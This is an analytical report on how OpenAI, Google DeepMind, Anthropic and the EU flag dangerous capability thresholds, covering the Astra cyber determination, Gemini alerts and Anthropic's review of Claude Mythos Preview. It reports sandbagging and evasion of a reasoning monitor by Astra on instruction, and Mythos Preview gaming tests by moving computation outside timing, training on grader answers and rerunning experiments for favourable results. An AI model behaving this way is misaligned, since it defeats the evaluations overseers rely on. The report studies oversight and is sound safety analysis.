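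On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
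- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had not established that Astra could do either, but it couldn't rule it out. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

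OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra flag as reasons for the slowdown. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, and the company restarted it on 28 August. Because the two causes overlapped, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the flag.

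On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after making the first warning public. OpenAI initially limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

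### The evidence for the Critical determination

Automated tests could not settle the question. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws, was partly suspect because the model's training data included some old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found two previously unknown flaws.

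OpenAI's specialists then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The specialists found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

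Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave more mixed results. On its test of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI's specialists describe success against two. OpenAI could have read the definition strictly and waited for more evidence, but it chose the more cautious reading, although this required stronger safeguards and restrictions on a product it wanted to sell. The case is good evidence that experts can provide useful information when benchmarks are saturated, since the specialists tested an ability that ExploitBench doesn't measure and noticed when their first result was too easy.

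The Astra case is weaker evidence for commitments made in advance. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but when Astra was flagged, the framework still listed detailed security measures only for the High level. OpenAI paused parts of the work and continued others under stricter controls. On 18 August, it was still planning a broader framework.

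OpenAI was writing the standard while the release of a finished or nearly finished product depended on it, and a commitment made in advance is meant to avoid that pressure. OpenAI can reply that it specified the missing safeguards in August, before it made the final determination. They included stronger isolation of test environments and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

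Under OpenAI's new monitoring, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. OpenAI's capability reviews have a less clear default. The framework sets no such deadline for the Safety Advisory Group to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it allows an urgent review.

### When a model hides what it can do

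Indicative thresholds work only if a model's score reflects its ability. To study deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

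Astra did this on instruction, so the result doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. A fall of 16 percentage points would keep many models below an indicative threshold. Under the framework, the options are to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Expert-led tests help less against sandbagging than against contamination, because a model could hold back in those too.

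### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its critical thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google sets an alert threshold below each level.

The flag used to be closer to a fixed rule. In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind gave its early warning tests a specific "pass" condition. It aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Under the current version, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The alert threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. These changes let Google respond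 to evidence that a test would miss, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell when an alert should have occurred.

After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes more safeguards. If Google judges the model to be far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, it can change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the threshold was too low to be useful. Because Google makes this decision about its own model, it should publish the old and new thresholds with its reasons.

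An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't identify the function's members or describe its relationship to the board, whereas OpenAI describes how its advisory group relates to its board.

### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Unlike an alert threshold, a Tracked Capability Level marks a smaller danger that warrants safeguards even if the model never becomes more capable.

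Google has defined two levels. A model reaches the first if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with "significant but not severe" harm. The second concerns models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. A model reaches it if Google can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then reviews the risk periodically, including from important uses inside the company.

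However, frontierrisk points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google doesn't explain how "significant" and "severe" harm differ in practice, or which tests would show that a model had reached the level for evading oversight. Two honest reviewers with the same results could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached either level.

### The alerts on Google's Gemini models

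Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes testing the model on two sets of difficult cybersecurity challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 in the older set but completed none of the 13 in the newer one. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical level, which requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. The company kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

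To interpret such scores, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate. The test measures skill, and the specialists estimate how much that skill would reduce the cost of a real attack.

The two scores, however, leave a wide range of ability between them unmeasured. The older set was almost saturated, while a model could make substantial progress on the newer one and still score zero, because Google counted only challenges solved from start to finish. Partial credit would help measure that progress. ExploitBench, for instance, gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements on the way to a working attack, so it can register improvement before a model completes an attack.

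Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, had already reached the same alert. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it later. Once every new model sets off the alert, it can't show which of them made a jump in capability. Google can still use it as a reminder to keep its safeguards, but a monitor would need a second, higher level to learn anything from the next model.

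Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did not reach even the alert threshold. Google attributed this to the revised framework, which it said was better calibrated to real-world harm.

Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously weaker than Deep Think in biology. It did notably better on a test about cloning DNA and showed no statistically significant change on a virology test. The alert therefore more likely ended because the criteria changed. Google had published the revised framework in September 2025, two months before the report, so it did not wait for the results to announce the new approach. It also kept its safeguards. But a reader who followed only the alerts would have thought the danger had fallen, without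 knowing that the criteria had changed. Judging the same model under both the old and the new criteria would prevent that mistake.

Google introduced its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, under tighter restrictions in September 2026. The company first gave access to trusted cybersecurity specialists and took part in a voluntary US government scheme for early access, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that the summary of Google's safety assessment could not rule out that Argon had reached several thresholds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

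### The European Union's compute figure and qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts with training compute, which is much easier to measure than skill. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

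A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof for removing the flag, as it does under METR's template for models with intermediate test scores.

The Commission can also designate a model below the figure. The Act's criteria for doing so include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give the relevant facts and its reasons.

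An alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The alert imposes no duties by itself, and the Commission decides what to do. It can request documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The panel has no direct right to a company's documents and must ask the Commission to request them. That could make it difficult to write a well-founded alert about a model whose most important test results are secret.

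Either the compute figure or the panel can trigger a flag, which neither the developer nor the panel can then cancel. This separates the people who can trigger a flag from those who profit from a release, which neither company's framework does.

The compute figure is a poor screen for capability jumps, though. Leading models have exceeded it since about 2023, so, like Google's cybersecurity alert, it no longer distinguishes between them. Like any measure of compute, it also does not account for better methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's figure, would match one trained two years earlier with 2 × 10²⁵. The presumption is better understood as a way to decide which developers owe the public an assessment. Detecting a jump then depends on those assessments and on the panel.

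Developers' frameworks and EU rules are becoming connected. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the Code of Practice under the AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, so much of the evidence a regulator sees will come from tests that the developer designed and judged.

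### Why developers keep discretion, and what outsiders think of it

Google says it relies on judgement because the science of risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also argues that nobody can always anticipate which safeguards a future model will need. OpenAI wants to be able to take the quality of a test into account. The Astra results support both companies on this point, because a fixed rule would have counted a contaminated score of 100% as good evidence and a rise in refusals as a rise in biological skill.

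Letting a developer judge what a test result means is easier to defend than letting it decide how much risk to accept. Google and OpenAI both let competitors' behaviour influence their safeguards. Google can consider whether equally capable models are already available with weaker protection. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than that developer.

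The reasoning is that withholding a model prevents little harm when people can already use a similar one. That may be true of a single release, but developers who act on this reasoning also contribute to the race to weaker triggers that Anterola and colleagues warn about. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect more clearly than Google's do.

Outside reviewers have mostly criticised how little the frameworks promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes it as better structured than its predecessor but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Among many safeguard results for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the framework doesn't establish whether that is enough.

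The broadest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that also criticised Google's unexplained safety buffer. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, including whether a company monitors defined risk indicators and whether it has people who can challenge management. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially by adopting what other developers already do.

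The study graded documents, so a company with a low score may do more than it has promised. But promises matter most when a company would prefer to do less. Nearly all the frameworks also lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Without one, an advisory group can tell management that a model has become more dangerous, but has no agreed figure to cite when arguing that the danger is too great.

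## The flag on Claude Mythos Preview and how it was reviewed

In April 2026, Anthropic's capability index turned sharply upwards with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company accepted that the model was well above the earlier trend but concluded that AI's contribution to research was not the reason. It relied largely on judgement because the tests it had used for this purpose were saturated.

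### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the OpenAI and Google frameworks, sets a critical threshold for automated research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold if it does either of two things:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
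- It dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace, through the automation of AI research.

Anthropic also describes the second condition as compressing two years of progress into one. It is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and it wants the threshold to catch such a loop early.

Only acceleration caused by AI counts. If a company doubles its computing budget and its models start to improve twice as fast, AI did not cause the acceleration. If its engineers write twice as much code with AI's help but their experiments still have to wait for chips, the models may improve hardly any faster than before. Anthropic expects that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling staff output.

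Anthropic therefore considers AI-driven acceleration unlikely if its index shows that capabilities haven't accelerated. If they have, the index doesn't show why, so someone must investigate the cause. Even a steady trend isn't completely reassuring, because AI could be making up for research that is otherwise getting harder.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior Anthropic employee, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A positive finding would be burdensome for the company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists measures that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach this level, including ambitious security projects and a central log of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats and suspicious behaviour. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, notes that some of the policy's stronger measures are only recommendations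 to the whole industry. One is that developers at certain thresholds should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic has not committed to doing this unconditionally on its own.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic had faced the same problem with its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to fully automate research. Most of the automated tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

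The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

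Anthropic let METR examine this argument along with some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who chose it might have thought the chance was 1% or 45%. The monitor in the running example couldn't decide from an answer of "below 50%" whether to call a review or to act.

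The survey's wording could also have influenced staff's answers. The title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out. The table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor issue, but thought it might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. They could lower their answers after a conversation, but the other 11 had no similar chance to raise theirs. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it received only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question and counted the missing answer as negative. METR treated that as a significant issue in its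 original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

The sample was also small. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers believed the model was close to the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. METR also had doubts, based on its own randomised trials, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

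METR's broadest objection was to the argument itself. AI that can't do everything a researcher does could still run all the experiments, write the code and analyse the results while people choose the direction. That might speed up progress enormously without replacing the research staff.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report.

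METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that might change earlier, such as the efficiency of its training methods and its spending on research. METR finished two versions of its review on 27 April, the second allowing for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the review.

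### How Mythos Preview changed the trend

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Before wide internal use began on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first time it had done so. The company published its full assessment on 7 April.

The automated research tests could no longer show that the model fell short. Mythos Preview passed the level that Anthropic equates with eight hours of skilled human work on every task that had such a level, and the 40-hour level on two of three tasks. It also cheated in two new ways. In one test, it moved the computation outside the part of the program being timed. In another, it trained a forecasting model on the answers the grader would use. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores.

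An outside group asked the model to rediscover the five main insights from an unpublished machine learning project. The model found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to develop and test the insights Mythos found. They also reported that the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The project may have been unusually easy to automate, since the model could quickly check whether an idea worked.

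With this model, Anthropic introduced a slope ratio based on its own version of Epoch AI's index. The calculation used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Under the scheme in the running example, the lowest ratio would trigger a review and the highest would trigger action.

The low figure comes from a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but the line after the breakpoint depends on one new model, Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview had come out a month later with the same score, that line would have been about a third less steep.

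The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret because it doesn't require a breakpoint. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend that rose by 13.6 points a year, which puts the model about five months ahead of the trend. That figure is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and Anthropic found that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model's lead look larger or smaller. The company also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at first. It gives no figures for this check, though they would help outsiders judge how often the screen raises false alarms.

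### What staff thought of the model

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it did not follow up.

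| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Initially gave at least an even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months | 5 | Up to 5 |
| Follow-up | With those five | None |
| Positive answers in Anthropic's final count | 0 | Up to 5 |

The first answers hardly differ, even though the index showed a large gain between the two models. Mythos may have been no closer to replacing a researcher, or staff may have raised their standards. The surveys were too small, and perhaps too different in wording, to tell which explanation is right. A screen based on the survey would not have raised a new flag.

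Respondents reported weaknesses in managing ambiguous week-long projects, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking work and following instructions. Some of these weaknesses may not last long. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

The roughly fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's separate staff poll came from answers that varied widely. Including that poll, the company had three measures of acceleration, and only the last one in this table bears directly on the threshold.

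| What had accelerated | Evidence | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The work of staff | Staff survey | About 4 times |
| Capability gains | Slope ratio | 1.86 to 4.3 times |
| Progress as a result of AI | Interviews, follow-up checks and a calculation from the staff survey | Below 2 times |

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

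Anthropic's most direct argument was that the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. If that is right, it explains the change in the trend without a feedback loop. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic considers the research details too sensitive to publish. The company gave external reviewers more information, but the system card describes only their findings on the model's abilities, not whether they agreed about the cause.

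Interviews are also weak evidence on this point. Researchers may remember their own ideas better than the many small tasks AI did for them, and METR's doubts about self-reports apply too. The claim covers only the gains Anthropic could identify, so AI might have contributed to others.

The second reason was timing. The index measures the progress that went into building Mythos Preview, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in later ones. This argument is correct, and anyone can check it, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop. If AI did cause the acceleration, an earlier model had crossed the threshold and Anthropic had missed it. The timing also limits the screen, which can detect a model's contribution to research only after that model has helped build another one.

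Anthropic's third reason was that a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't make progress four times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't supply more of it. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. It did not publish the calculation, but a simple formula gives an idea of how much depends on the assumptions:

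progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)ᵉ

The exponent *e* measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double the pace of progress, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an *e* of about 0.4. At that value, a 5.6-fold gain would double the pace.

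Both estimates support Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but they differ greatly on how far below. Anthropic's estimate leaves plenty of room, while by Greenblatt's a moderate further improvement would be enough to cross it. The survey figure is too imprecise to be reassuring if the margin is that small, because it came from an informal poll and Anthropic warned against expecting reliable numbers from quick reactions.

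Finally, Anthropic investigated each early claim that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had carried out a person's plan well rather than discovering something independently. These findings are useful evidence because they come from specific cases, but Anthropic did not publish the cases. The company also acknowledges that it looked mainly at positive claims, so, as in the Opus 4.6 survey, its checks could lower the estimate of AI's contribution but could not find contributions that nobody had noticed.

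Anthropic calls the four reasons independent, but three of them rely on what its staff noticed or reported about AI's help. If staff underestimated that help, all three would be wrong in the same direction. The fourth, the timing argument, doesn't have this problem, but it can't show what caused the acceleration.

The officer's decision depended most on a broader judgement that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used extensively in daily work, did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic gave examples of the model's failures. In one, it wrote a technical tutorial with several factual errors, some of which remained after the user asked it to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, many of which repeated identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the model's limits,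 so they can't show how often it succeeded. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model anyway

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, not because of the flag for automated research. It instead gave the model to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. The system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the release.

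The most important decision about the model was therefore based on evidence from outside the formal threshold review. Someone monitoring only automated research would have recorded that the model was flagged, that the flag was explained, and that no action followed.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested Anthropic's claims against the public evidence. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

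Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI traced much of the confusion to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks used in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were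 already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model was reasonable even without a clear gain in finding flaws, because a large gain in exploiting them is dangerous by itself.

### What later models showed

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This fits Anthropic's view that the jump had a specific cause and did not mark a lasting acceleration.

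It is only weak support, though. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not extend the frontier and could not affect the slope ratio. Staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for about seven weeks, which may have been too short for its help to show in another model.

In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. This is consistent with Anthropic's April decision, which ruled out an acceleration as large as a doubling but not a smaller one that could lead to it.

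In June, Anthropic released a successor in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic judged that the model's gains in automated research were on the expected trend, and METR's outside tests were consistent with that.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic found that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace, according to a news report on Webull. It rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. In the February report, Anthropic had called the risk both "very low" and "low for the time being", so the new label is not clearly an increase. The drop in confidence is probably more informative than the label. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests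 no longer registered improvements.

Anthropic had begun building CoBench to replace those tests. CoBench uses problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved and measures how often a model can find the underlying cause. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, and it estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
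|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, little more than a month of progress at the old rate. thezvi suspects this understates the model's capabilities because Anthropic may not have trained it in a wide range of general skills. A screen that used only the index could easily miss such a model, although its higher CoBench score matters more for automated research. Mythos 5's lower score is a reason not to read too much into small differences.

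CoBench also gives the officer a number to compare with the next result. In April, the main evidence was a general impression that the model couldn't replace researchers, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell what would have changed that impression.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October. This doesn't prove the April decision wrong, because by October Anthropic had newer models and six more months of experience with AI. But if AI caused most of the acceleration, the margin in April was probably closer to Greenblatt's estimate than to Anthropic's.

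### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Anthropic's strongest defence is that the index and the threshold measure different things. Better training methods, more computing power or more staff could all push the slope ratio above 2, so a company that treated every such increase as a sign of automated research would often be wrong. Anthropic also published the result that counted against it, including the highest ratio, and described its uncertainty.

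The company argues that its judgement was well informed but hard to explain to outsiders. It says Mythos Preview tends to do well on any task defined clearly enough for a formal test, so its remaining weaknesses appear mainly in daily work. This is plausible, and the outside testers noticed similar weaknesses. But a company could make the same argument about a model that had crossed the threshold. High test scores would then not count as proof that it had, and the opinion of the company's own staff would decide.

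METR's criticisms of the February survey apply more strongly to the April decision. Months of public use eventually provided evidence about Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's report had lacked. The public could not use Mythos Preview, so outsiders had fewer ways to discover a mistake.

thezvi's main criticism is of how companies treat thresholds in general. Anthropic changed the wording of its risk thresholds between the two Risk Reports. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. thezvi would rather they kept to the rule and accepted the cost, but also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about which models to release.

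Anthropic's description of the threshold strengthens the case for caution. In the August report, Anthropic described a doubling of the pace as a potential early warning, not evidence that the danger had arrived. The outcome it fears most is an effective increase in AI research of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. If a doubling is an early warning, waiting for proof that AI caused it uses up the lead time the warning is meant to provide.

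Anthropic could have accepted its own explanation for the jump but kept the flag open until an independent reviewer had checked the cause. The reviewer would need to see the research records as well as test the finished model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body connected with Anthropic's governance, can request an outside review of the Risk Report but did not do so in August.

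## Testing whether the combined system works

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview was a single case, and one case can't show how often a monitor's flags are right. To find that out, the monitor has to test the whole system, in this order:

1. Define what counts as a capability jump.
2. Freeze the screen's rule and the panel's procedure.
3. Backtest the rule on past data, one date at a time.
4. Inject artificial jumps and count how many the system catches.
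5. Run the system on cases where no jump can have occurred.
6. Score live forecasts.

The definition and the rule come first because anyone who has already seen the results can usually find a version that fits them.

### Defining the event

Definitions can fail in unexpected ways. In experiments on small language models, Howe first dated the arrival of a skill to the point where a training run reached half of its own highest score. A single unusually high score late in training could therefore change the date. After this kind of definition failed twice, Howe adopted a fixed level that a model had to reach at two checks in a row. A capability monitor could likewise define a jump as a gain of at least 5 index points beyond the trend and require a second evaluation to confirm it.

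Growth in METR's time horizon is a poor way to define a jump in capability because equal multiples don't always represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let a task's difficulty for AI rise unevenly with the time it takes a person, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the leading models that followed it crossed most of this easy stretch. A backtest over that period could record a jump caused by the time-horizon scale rather than by a faster gain in capability.

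The date of an event also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a 90% acceleration in its capability index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024. A flag in July 2024 would have been three months late by the index but three months early by the horizon, so the definition of the event has to specify the measure as well as the size of the gain.

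### Freezing the rule and replaying the past

Before the backtest, the monitor should publish the flag level, the list of benchmarks, and how soon a jump must follow a flag for the flag to count as correct. It should also state which results would make it abandon the rule. Howe set such failure conditions in a public log and reported that four of them were met.

In the backtest, the monitor applies the rule at each past date, using only the information available at the time. Epoch AI used this procedure to compare trend curves. For its capability index, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. It decided in advance that accuracy over six months would be the main test. On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best.

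Some hindsight still got in. A monitor at work in June 2024 had no reason to sort models into those two groups. One version of the analysis also filled the days between record-breaking models with a straight line, which nobody could have drawn until the second model came out. Neither shortcut undermines Epoch AI's conclusion, since it was asking whether progress had accelerated and its other versions agreed. In a backtest of a warning rule, both would be cheating. (Anthropic refitted its index at each earlier release date, which is the right kind of check, but published no figures.)

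A subtler problem is that index scores change as new benchmark results come in. In the data behind Epoch AI's article, whose newest model is from December 2025, o1-mini scores 136.4, about 4 points above the best earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.3. The jump looks doubtful because the bottom of o1-mini's uncertainty range, 130.8, is below the old record. In another version of the data, the jump looks decisive because o1-mini's whole range lies above the trend. A monitor should keep a dated copy of every score it uses, since a rule that works on revised scores might have failed on the originals.

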